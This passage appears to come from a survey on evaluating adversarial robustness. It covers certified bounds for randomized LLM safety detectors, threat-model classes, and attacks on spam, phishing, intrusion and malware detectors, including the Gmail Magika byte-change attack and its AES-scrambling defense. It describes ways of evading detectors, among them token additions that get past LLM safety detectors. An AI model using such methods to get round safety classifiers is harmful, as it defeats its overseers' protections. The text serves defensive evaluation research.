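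Chen and colleagues call these figures loose. They expected true robustness to be low because their attack could add 20 tokens to a request, enough to change what it appears to mean. Randomness makes adversarial examples hard to find because the same input gives a different result each time, so an attack can miss many of them. With only an upper limit of 88%, an evaluator can't tell a good defense from one that merely disrupts the search, so Chen and colleagues also calculated certificates.

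The masking defense shows how such a proof works. Suppose a safety detector gives each request a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the system averages the scores over many copies of the request, masking each token with probability β. Let p be this average for a harmful request. An attacker now replaces d of its tokens. With probability βᵈ, the masks happen to cover all d replacements, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case, every other copy gets a score of 0. Therefore

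average score under attack ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ).

If β is 0.9 and p is 0.95, replacing five tokens cannot lower the average below 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54. Replacing six could lower it to 0.48. If the system blocks every request with an average of at least 0.5, the certificate covers any replacement of up to five tokens, however the attacker chooses them. However, the detector has to recognize harmful requests with about 90% of their tokens hidden. The evaluator also has to estimate p from samples and use a cautious lower estimate.

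For images, researchers add random noise instead of masks. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each pixel and a classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly, no perturbation shorter than about 1.28σ can bring that share below half. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, not the largest single change.

Chen and colleagues obtained their best text certificates by replacing tokens at random rather than masking them. A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02, meaning the proof covered about two replaced tokens anywhere in a request. The average was 6.41 for a detector based on Llama-3-8B against an attacker who can change only a section at the end.

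That is well short of the 20 tokens the attack could add. For changes that large, most requests probably have no certificate, and the true robustness of the randomized defenses could be almost anywhere below the measured 62% to 88%. Better attacks might lower this upper limit. The proof uses only the detector's average score on the original request, so it has to hold for every detector with that average. Researchers would need to know more about the detector to raise the lower limit without changing the defense.

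## Attacks that test a deployed system

Worst-case tests of image classifiers usually assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model but can make only small changes to the input. A spammer knows much less about the filter but can change the message much more freely, so the same test wouldn't suit a spam filter. A realistic test has to match what the attacker knows, how many tries they get and what they can send. It also has to target the whole system, because the attacker doesn't care which part of it fails.

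### What the attacker may submit

In their 2018 paper on the rules of adversarial example research, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks into five classes by the inputs an attacker may use.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that no person could detect it | A stop sign with changes too small for anyone to notice |
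| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem real to a person | A television advertisement that sounds harmless but makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or does the required job | An image that a spammer makes from scratch to carry an advertisement |
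| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever gets the face recognition on a stolen phone to unlock it |

Which class applies depends largely on who sees or hears the attack. The boxing fans want the stream to stay up, so they will tolerate obvious cropping or a thick border. The advertisement only needs to sound harmless if someone is in the room, and that person will notice anyway if the assistant confirms the purchase aloud. Nobody is watching the thief, so that attack doesn't need to look harmless.

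Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would need to make a change indistinguishable from the original input. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or goes unnoticed for longer. But if it fails, they can make a more obvious one or start from a different input. The limits on pixel changes in most published defenses most closely match attacks that require indistinguishable changes, so testing a defense only within those limits covers far fewer inputs than a real attacker could send.

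### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers about small perturbations often use the stop sign as their practical example, but an attacker could knock a sign over more easily than alter it subtly. The stickers that researchers have used to fool sign classifiers were also easy to see.

An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a fallen sign would "trick" the model every time. Knocking the sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works despite changes in lighting, angle and image size that can spoil a subtle alteration. A defense against subtle alterations doesn't prevent this attack, so a useful test of the car would include an intersection where the sign is missing.

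In other cases, people check the model's output. Some researchers had suggested that a driver could alter a license plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph, and a driver who is wrongly ticketed can challenge the ticket in court. The attacker would do better to make the plate unreadable to people as well as the camera. Similarly, if a check made a cash machine read too large an amount, a bank teller would see the correct amount in the image, and the bank would soon reverse the payment. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found that attackers have options other than adversarial examples, and said it was unclear how the standard threat model applies to real deployments.

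### A digit classifier that had withstood small changes

Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well robustness to small changes carries over to larger ones. They used the best available defense for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The defense was a classifier adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit.

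Gilmer and colleagues imagined a social media site using such a classifier to block humiliating pictures of a particular person. The attacker can change a picture as much as they like, provided it still clearly shows the victim. For digits, the equivalent rule is that people can still read the number. Gilmer and colleagues counted every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the digit, and everything else as background. When they let the attacker change the background freely but not the digit, accuracy fell to 0%.

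A cruder attack drew a random line across the image and tried again if the classifier still gave the right answer. It used only the classifier's answers and found an error after a median of six queries.

An attacker can easily make six queries on their own computer, but not on a site that bans an account after one blocked upload. If every random line had the same chance of success, a median of six would mean each try works about 11% of the time, and an attacker with three tries would succeed about 29% of the time. The number of tries matters much less for the background attack if the attacker can prepare the image in advance.

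These results did not refute the original defense, which had claimed robustness only to small changes. Carlini and colleagues explain in their 2019 guide that attacks outside a defense's stated threat model can show that it has limited practical use, but don't "break" it. The altered digits were so far from the originals, by the usual measures of distance, that a limit loose enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues therefore thought that better defenses against small changes were unlikely to stop the background attack.

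A defender could train the classifier on images with lines through them, and it would probably learn to ignore lines. Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving some kinds of alteration out of training, then testing on those to see whether the classifier has learned anything more general. This is a reasonable way to simulate attackers whose next method is unknown, although an attacker can still look for an alteration that the evaluator didn't think of.

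If the defender can retrain after attackers commit to a trick, the defender only has to recognize what attackers are already doing. Published defenses mostly have to withstand any attack that somebody designs after seeing them, which is much harder. Spam filtering is partly like the first case because both sides keep adapting, so an evaluator of a spam filter should also measure how quickly the provider can respond to a new trick.

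### Do real attackers use gradients?

Gradient-based attacks are the standard tool for estimating the worst case. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers in practice mostly guess. The team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, and described how Facebook filters spam.

Facebook's system has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other methods. The outer layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the innermost layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer. The response may also be delayed and reflect the output of several layers, so the spammer may not know what the system detected, or when. An attack that needs a prompt answer to every query would not get one. Apruzzese and colleagues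 call systems like this "invisible".

In a talk with the same title, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also studied phishing pages from a security company whose deep learning detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

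*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces counts of the tricks found in 100 phishing pages that had got past a company's detector. They included cropping (20 pages), leaving out the visible logo (13), adding a background pattern (8) and masking (3). Only the attackers know whether they used these tricks to evade the detector, but such tricks can work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports that removing the logo defeats detectors that rely on it to identify the imitated brand. In tests based on 110 popular websites, simple and adversarial alterations both significantly weakened logo-based detection.

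This evidence could miss good gradient-based attacks. Experts saw the 9,000 pages because the detector was unsure about them, but such an attack could make a detector confident that a page was safe, and the experts would never see it. Incident databases likewise contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. At the end of the talk, the researchers asked whether real attackers compute gradients and said they could not prove it yet.

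Gradients may also matter less than the other work an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, another security company, who said that the optimization was less expensive than building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team needed 608 but was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If time mattered most, the third-placed team may have had the more efficient attack, despite using almost twice as many queries. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labor.

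Network intrusion detectors, which watch an organization's traffic for signs of a break-in, are especially hard to attack with gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023; revised March 2026) points out that outsiders cannot see the detector's output, which makes query attacks impractical. An attacker can still alter traffic blindly, with inconsistent results, or design the changes on a substitute model trained on similar data. Either way, the attacker has to change the traffic itself, rather than the measurements the detector computes from it, and the traffic must remain malicious. In the paper's experiments, regularly retraining the detector on recent data made gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data.

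The same researchers nevertheless used such attacks in a later study, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), which gave the attacker full access to about 2,200 versions of a detector. They call this access "highly unrealistic", but argue that a model that withstands these attacks should do even better in practice. The versions that held up best were small networks with about 30 input measurements and ReLU, a common component that turns negative values into zero.

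This argument works only if the attacks were strong. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, which hinders an attacker who follows gradients but not one who alters traffic blindly. They consider blind alterations the most practical attack on these systems, but their experiments used only gradient-based attacks. An evaluator would also have to test blind alterations to learn how the small network would perform in a real organization.

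### How much access attackers have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack, and 34.6% gave them the access needed for a black-box attack. A quarter gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

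Survey respondents also reported how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Share of respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
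| More than 100,000, with a limit | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range that is rare in practice, since most systems allow either very few queries or as many as the attacker likes. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works within any higher limit. At least 24.1% of respondents allowed that many, so the mismatch is smaller than it appears in the table. The survey still supports testing with far fewer queries, because an attack that needs only a handful could also be used on many of the systems in the "fewer than 100" row.

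The researchers recruited survey respondents mainly through social media and professional networks. These percentages are shares of those respondents, not of the systems that criminals want to attack, and a model in the 4.1% could be protecting a very large number of people.

### Query and transfer attacks as tests

Evaluators imitate an outsider mainly through query attacks and transfer attacks. SPSA is a query attack that needs the model's confidence scores, which it uses to estimate gradients.

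If the system returns only a label, the evaluator can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually toward the input they want to use, undoing any step that makes the model answer correctly. The result is an input close to the one they wanted that the model still gets wrong. Carlini and colleagues say that this method, called the boundary attack, often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks do, but needs many more queries.

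A transfer attack is built against a substitute model, so it can work even if the attacker never sees the real system's output. The 2019 guide recommends making the substitute as similar as possible to the defended model and choosing examples that the substitute gets wrong with high confidence.

The guide recommends both methods mainly as checks for gradient masking, but for a deployed system they may be the main test. The evaluator then needs to report how many queries each successful attack took, and to train the substitute only on data and code that an attacker could obtain. Otherwise the result doesn't describe the attacker the operator is worried about. The result also applies only to attackers with no more access than the test assumed, so an operator who relies on a black-box result has to keep the model's parameters private.

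### The Gmail case

Google had published the parameters of a model that helped protect Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) examined what an attacker could do with those parameters. The team came from Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission for the tests.

Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most advanced malware scanners on all of them. It first checks each file for signs of known malware. If it finds none, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner specialized for that type. A neural network called Magika does part of this sorting. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which would be much harder than fooling Magika.

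Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the published version of Magika, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results. Anyone could therefore have downloaded the parameters and computed gradients, so a white-box attack was realistic here, although it is unrealistic for an intrusion detector. Magika's developers had said that they had not designed it to resist adversarial examples. Gmail adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools.

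Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, regardless of size. The researchers adapted a gradient-based attack on language models to choose which of those bytes to change. They began with 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types Magika recognized, and ignored whether the altered files would still work. Changing five bytes in each file was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of them.

Malware that no longer runs is useless to an attacker, so researchers repeated the attack on seven common file formats, allowing only changes that kept the file valid. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes of changes, and always succeeded with more.

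These percentages measure how often Magika misidentified a file's type, not how often malware would have reached an inbox. To test the whole system, the researchers sent one altered malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. They also had to get around several simpler checks, and their workaround could stop some recipients' computers from opening the file. This showed that an attack on the whole system could work under certain conditions, but one file isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

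Nasr and colleagues begin by quoting Apruzzese's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. They say the usual explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. For Gmail, the gradient-based attack may have been the easier way, though Nasr and colleagues did not report that any criminal had used it.

### What a defender may keep secret

Even if Google had stopped publishing the parameters, security engineers would usually assume that attackers would find out how the defense works. This assumption is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Encryption follows it, since everyone can know the method as long as the key is secret.

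Carlini and colleagues accept a small secret of this kind if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. The defender must be able to generate a new one quickly after a leak, and an attacker must learn nothing about it by querying the system. For example, a defense might add the same secret list of random numbers to every output. An attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can recover the list by subtracting that estimate from the actual output. If the defense instead draws new random numbers for each input, the old ones don't help the attacker.

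Nasr and colleagues tested several defenses that relied on the attacker not having the exact model. They assumed the attacker still knew the model's design and training method and could collect similar data.

They first retrained Magika from a different random starting point. An attack that was built on one substitute model and changed at most ten bytes then succeeded 35% of the time, down from 90% with full access. But when the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate rose most of the way back to 90%.

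Next, they kept secret which parts of the file the model read. An attacker with thousands of substitutes could still get above 90%. An attacker could also work out where those parts were likely to be from the system's outputs on specially prepared files, which reduced the resources the attack needed. This secret therefore failed the condition that attackers must not be able to extract it.

Adversarial training to withstand ten changed bytes lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training to withstand 15 lowered it to below 90%. Even a small drop affects millions of people on a service as large as Gmail. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered also still worked almost every time.

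The defense that Google adopted uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Full AES uses at least ten rounds, and its output looks so random that a model could not learn to recognize file types from it. After one round, enough of the pattern remains for the model to learn. An attacker without the key can train substitute models with other keys, but the changes that fool those models mostly don't fool the real one. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

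To test this defense, the researchers gave the attacker enough computing power to train 512 substitutes, each with a different key. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time, and some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes by the model on heavily altered files. Google then deployed the defense in Gmail.

The defender can replace the key, but would presumably have to retrain the model, because it learned from files scrambled with the old key. It is less clear that the key can't be extracted. One round of AES is much weaker than the full method, so AES's long record of resisting attack doesn't show that the key is safe. The main test also covered only attackers who relied on substitutes.

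Other attacks remain possible. An attacker who could test many files directly on Gmail's model would do better than one who used substitute models. An attacker who obtained both the new parameters and the key could run a white-box attack again. Even random changes can fool the model if they alter enough bytes.

### Why the researchers count this as a success

The attacker in the first result (90% with 13 bytes) had the model's parameters, while the attacker in the second (20% with 50 bytes) had neither the parameters nor the key. Because the attackers had different knowledge, comparing these results would be a poor way to compare the two models' worst-case robustness. But for Gmail, the purpose of the defense was to deny attackers that knowledge.

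The number of changed bytes is also an imperfect measure of how difficult an attack is. A limit on changes to a photograph makes some sense because a person may look at it and too large a change could alter what it shows. But nobody reads the raw bytes of an attachment, so changing 100 bytes in a part of the file that nobody sees is no more suspicious than changing ten. A program is also still malicious if it does something malicious, however much its author has rewritten it.

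Nasr and colleagues still find the count useful for comparing defenses and for showing that a model is fragile if a few bytes can fool it. They acknowledge that it doesn't measure an attacker's real effort. The number of substitute models is probably a better measure of that effort, since training 512 of them takes computing power, data and expertise. For query attacks, the number of files an attacker could send before Gmail detected the attack would matter more than either.

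They aimed to make Magika robust enough that it would be "no longer the weakest link" in Gmail's defenses. They did not try to make it impossible to fool, which researchers had failed to do for any such model in more than ten years. A model that still fails on 20% of heavily altered files can be good enough for their goal if attackers have easier ways in or if every way in costs more than it earns.

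The results show that publishing Magika no longer gives attackers the shortcut it once did. It remains unclear which part of Gmail is now the weakest, because the researchers measured how hard it was to fool Magika but not to get past the scanners behind it.

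## Whether a result obtained for one purpose supports another

Carlini and colleagues, whose 2019 guide lists the three purposes, also make the strongest argument against treating them differently. They write that an evaluator needs some idea of a defense's maximum vulnerability, whether the motive is security, worst-case measurement or comparison with people. They conclude that every evaluation should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend as long as it takes to develop the best possible attack. If they are right, a good evaluation done for any one of these purposes could serve all three.

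### The argument for a single attacker

The guide applies Kerckhoffs' principle even to attackers who have no access to the model's parameters, so these attackers are assumed to know which method protects the model and can adapt to it. Researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defenses, so a determined attacker might still defeat a new defense that withstands those attacks.

For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defense against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Carlini and David Wagner ran such tests in 2017, but only to show that some defenses failed even against this very weak attacker. They now regret not making this clear, and ask other researchers not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

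Past evaluations also support the argument. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers by Carlini and his co-authors had shown by July 2018 that 18 published defenses were less robust than reported. Researchers broke another 13 in 2020.

### The argument that this is too pessimistic

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, warned that if an evaluation gives the attacker an unrealistic amount of information, "our model may be overly pessimistic". An attacker who knows the learning algorithm, its input features and all its training data can rebuild the exact classifier and design the best attack against it. Gilmer and colleagues quote this warning when they argue that a social media site might reasonably assume that attackers get only a few tries.

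In the original paper, the warning immediately follows a statement of Kerckhoffs' principle, so Huang and colleagues weren't recommending secrecy. They usually assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, and they tell designers to be careful about assuming that the features are secret. They think it is more reasonable to assume that the attacker lacks some of the data, because companies often protect user data separately.

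One of their examples tests both a realistic attacker and an all-knowing one against a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like on a large network. The attacker adds junk traffic while the detector is learning, so that it will later miss an attempt to overwhelm part of the network. (This is an attack on training rather than an adversarial example, but it raises the same question about what attackers know.) An attacker who could see the traffic on only one link raised the share of attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28% by increasing average traffic by 10%. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link. They acknowledged that nobody could know this, but studied the case to understand the attack's limits. An operator would care more about the 28%, while the all-knowing attacker is useful for measuring the worst case.

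Both sides agree that evaluations should assume an attacker who knows about the defense and adapts to it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* also advises designers to plan for such attackers, but it argues that most relevant attackers can't make small changes to a model's input and wouldn't limit themselves to small changes if they could. The two sides disagree about which inputs the attacker may send, what else the attacker knows, and how many resources an attack may use.

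Much of this disagreement disappears if "infinitely thorough" refers only to how carefully the attacker plans. If a site bans an account after three bad uploads, the evaluator can let the attacker spend years choosing the best three pictures without allowing a fourth. This fits the guide's other advice, which is to set limits on the attacker before the evaluation starts.

Some defenses work only by making attacks take more time and effort. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible key to the scrambling that protects Gmail's file classifier, so an evaluation with no time limit would count that defense as a failure. Ordinary encryption would fail too, which is why cryptographers assume the attacker has limited computing power. "Security and Machine Learning in the Real World" found that attacks on the products it studied seldom worked the first time, even when the attacker knew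 every component. It therefore suggests that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. An evaluation that allowed unlimited tries would not measure how much this helps.

The evaluator should therefore assume a thorough attacker when choosing the attack method, but for a deployed system, the limits on inputs, access and cost must be those an attacker of that system would face.

### From white-box robustness to black-box robustness

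Carlini and colleagues write that robustness under white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the other way around. If 60% of images have no adversarial example within the permitted changes, a black-box attacker limited to those changes can't cause an error on any of those images.

This inference holds only if both attackers have the same goal and the same permitted inputs. The white-box figure must also be a certificate or close to the true worst case, because a search that fails to find an attack gives only an upper limit on robustness.

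Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results that violate the second condition. For example, a paper may report that a model is more accurate under white-box attack than under black-box attack, or more accurate against an attacker who accepts any wrong label than against one who wants a particular label. Either result suggests that the supposedly stronger attack missed inputs that fool the model.

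Gilmer and colleagues fooled a digit classifier with random lines that went beyond the pixel limit used in the white-box tests. The classifier fails the first condition because the outsider could send inputs that the white-box attacker could not.

Even when both conditions hold, a white-box result gives only a minimum for black-box accuracy, so it can't rank two defenses for black-box use. For example, model A might have a white-box robust accuracy of 50% and model B 5%, but against outsiders with only a few tries, A might be right 55% of the time and B 80%. An operator who faced only such outsiders would be better off with B. Gmail's classifier resembles B in that its protection depends on attackers not having both the parameters and the key.

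### From failure under small changes to failure under real attack

In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small perturbations doesn't imply robustness to more realistic attacks, but they think a model that isn't robust to small perturbations will "almost certainly" not be robust to more realistic attacks either. Rando and colleagues similarly call robustness to small perturbations a necessary but not sufficient condition.

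Real attackers usually have more freedom than the standard test allows, so if a tiny change fools the model, they can use that change or a larger one. This reasoning works well for a picture that someone uploads to a website, because the uploader controls every pixel. The attacker must still be able to find the change and gain something from the error.

Attackers often lack that control over the input. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) studied detectors for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Such a detector might use the number of connections, the total bytes and the bytes per connection. Projected gradient descent can change each separately and produce a record of 100 connections, 50 bytes per connection and 7,000 bytes in total. No real traffic could match that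 record, since 100 times 50 is 5,000. In the study, none of the examples this attack produced obeyed the rules for valid traffic.

The researchers also used an attack called FENCE, which changes related measurements together so that real traffic could produce the altered values. Undefended detectors missed all the traffic that FENCE altered for one botnet, but only 15% and 29% for two others. Projected gradient descent had produced adversarial examples for all three, so its success poorly predicted how well a realistic attack would work. A better realistic attack might have raised the two lower figures.

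An attacker usually can't edit the pixels that a camera sends to a model, and has to put an object in front of the camera instead. "Security and Machine Learning in the Real World" reports that such objects often fooled a video system in some frames but not in others. So a pixel change that works on one photograph may not correspond to any object that would fool the system for long enough to matter.

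In both cases, the assumption that real attackers can send every input used in the test is false. Carlini and colleagues may still be right about most image models, but their claim would then be a prediction that a model confused by tiny changes will also be easy to confuse in other ways. An operator can treat a failed small-perturbation test as a warning, but needs to test a realistic attack to confirm it.

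### From robustness under small changes to better security

Defenders would save a lot of work if robustness to small perturbations generally improved security. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, producing one realistic adversarial example took an average of 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for an artificial one made with projected gradient descent. The researchers trained some models on artificial examples and others on realistic ones, then tested both against a realistic attack. The table shows the share of attacked inputs that the models classified correctly.

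| Task | No extra training | Trained on artificial examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (one of three botnets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For botnets, the low-compute training was 100% effective against the FENCE attack, with little loss in performance on ordinary traffic. But FENCE relies on gradients, so testing with an attack that doesn't use them would be a useful check on that result.

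For tweets, the artificial attack changed characters, which would turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, which would turn the same phrase into "faintly executed comedy". Training on misspellings gave about a quarter of the improvement from training on synonyms. Misspellings are unrealistic if the text has to look natural, but spammers used them heavily in the 2000s, so training on them might have been more useful for a spam filter.

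For malware, the artificial examples hardly helped, even when the researchers used four times as many. Two other artificial attacks lowered accuracy by up to 0.9 points, but that is only about ten files and could easily be chance. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) nevertheless warns that training on unrealistic changes can make a detector more vulnerable. It advises training on all the changes that attackers can really make to a file, and no others.

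Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different results by comparing how the attacks changed the inputs. For botnets, the artificial and realistic attacks moved the measurements in nearly the same direction, and both relied mainly on the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware, the directions were much less alike, and the realistic attack moved the files much further. The researchers conclude that artificial examples help only if their changes are similar to realistic ones in direction and size and affect similar features. This fits all three tasks, but a defender needs some realistic examples to check whether the artificial ones are similar enough.

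#### When a certified model is wrong

Training a model to ignore small changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was certified on 87% of its test images against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

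The researchers altered 100 digits within that limit to make people read them as different digits. Their automatic method first looked for the most similar image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It changed people's answers for 37% of the images, and editing by hand changed them for 88%. The certified model agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the hand-edited ones. These figures are about what we'd expect if the model nearly always kept its original answer, as the certificate guaranteed.

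The certificate was valid, but it relied on the assumption that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the limit. If a change of 0.35 can turn a 3 into a 5, a model whose output stays the same under every change of up to 0.4 must get that 5 wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.3 would avoid this error, but the model might then fail on a larger change that leaves the 3 readable. A distance measure that always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits could solve the problem, but constructing one is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

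The problem also occurs with small changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to this kind of attack than undefended models. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same pattern for other image classifiers with state-of-the-art robustness.

#### When the defense lowers clean accuracy

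Inferring better security also assumes that the defended model is no worse on other inputs, which is false when the defense lowers clean accuracy. The operator then has to compare the extra errors on ordinary inputs with the attacks prevented, as in the break-even calculation. An attacker who submits ordinary inputs will also find an error sooner.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that without certainty about attackers' constraints and capabilities, greater robustness "has no clear relationship to security". The botnet result shows that robustness to artificial changes can sometimes help a lot, but the defender has to show that it helps against realistic attacks and does little harm elsewhere.

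### Attacks outside the stated threat model

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who attacks a published defense to stay within its threat model. In their example, a defense is claimed to withstand perturbations whose total length, measured over all the pixels, is at most 1.5. An attacker who instead changes each pixel by less than 0.1 may learn something useful, but hasn't broken the defense if the total length exceeds 1.5.

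The rule follows from the designers' claim that inputs in a certain set won't make the model fail. Only an input from that set can prove the claim wrong.

A company that uses the defense makes a different claim, perhaps that people can't post banned pictures on its site. The research paper's threat model doesn't restrict the site's users, so a user who gets a banned picture through by drawing a line across it has proved the company wrong, even if the line changes the picture far more than the paper allows.

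The rule could let designers protect a weak defense by defining the threat model very narrowly, for example by claiming robustness only to attacks that take ten gradient steps. To prevent this, the guide says that a threat model must not restrict the attacker's approach and that designers should justify any limit on perturbations. If they claim that a defense improves robustness in general, they should also test it on random rotations and shifts, common image distortions and increasing amounts of random noise, without training on them, and failures on these tests count against the general claim.

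Some disputes arise because a defense's designers never stated the threat model clearly. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers who adapted could get past many methods for detecting adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the papers proposing these methods often didn't specify whether the defender had to anticipate new attacks or could respond to attacks already in use. The methods had failed against new attacks, but Carlini and Wagner hadn't discussed whether the same methods might be useful against attacks already in use.

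### Two requirements on the 2019 checklist

The guide's checklist of severe flaws includes separate threat model requirements for two of the purposes. If the motive is security, the threat model must realistically describe some adversary. For "worst-case randomized defenses", it must capture the perturbation space. "Randomized" probably refers to the unforeseen chance events that the guide mentions when it introduces worst-case measurement.

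An evaluation can easily meet the requirements of one purpose but not the other. A test of a spam filter against the twenty tricks spammers used last month reflects real attacks but covers only a tiny part of the possible messages, so it can't establish the filter's worst-case performance. A white-box search over all changes of up to 8/255 to an attached image covers its perturbation set well, but few spammers would work within that limit, so the search can't establish that the filter will stop much spam.

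Both requirements appear alongside others that apply to every defense, including that the attacker knows how the defense works and that the evaluator uses adaptive attacks. So under the guide, evaluations for both purposes must be equally thorough, but what the attacker may do depends on the purpose. The checklist has no separate requirement for comparisons with humans, which would at least need people's scores on the same inputs.

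### Small perturbations as basic research

Small perturbations may be worth studying even if no attacker would use them. In a footnote to Gilmer and colleagues' paper, Goodfellow argued that studying them is useful basic research if it reveals fundamental techniques, shortcomings or advances in deep networks. This work might also have implications for security later.

According to the same paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best defenses trained directly on the toy problem, and their robustness didn't seem to extend to other threat models.

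This is a good reason not to present such defenses as security products, but we can still learn something about networks from the research. Rando and colleagues argue similarly that language model researchers who can't solve narrow, formal problems have little hope of solving the broader ones. Solving the narrow problem wouldn't by itself make a product secure, so any security benefit would need its own test.

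| Result | Claim | Does the result support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate, or a white-box figure close to the true worst case | Black-box attackers can do no better | Yes, if they have the same goal and may send only the same inputs |
| A white-box attack fails | Black-box attacks will fail too | Only weakly, until checks show that the attack was strong |
| A system withstands realistic black-box attacks | The model has good worst-case robustness | No, because an attacker with more access or other inputs may succeed |
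| Small changes make a model fail | Real attackers can defeat the system | Only if they can find and send those changes, and gain from the error |
| A defense improves robustness to small changes | A product that uses it is more secure | Only if it also stops realistic attacks, and the benefit outweighs any extra ordinary errors |
| An attack outside the threat model succeeds | The defense's published claim is false | No |
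| The same attack succeeds | A product that uses the defense is at risk | Yes, if the product's attackers can carry it out and gain from it |
| A model has high robust accuracy | The model is close to human performance | Only with people's scores on the same inputs, and labels that are still correct |
| An experiment with small changes explains why networks fail | The work is useful basic research | Yes, even if no attacker would make such changes |

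## The distinction applied to language models

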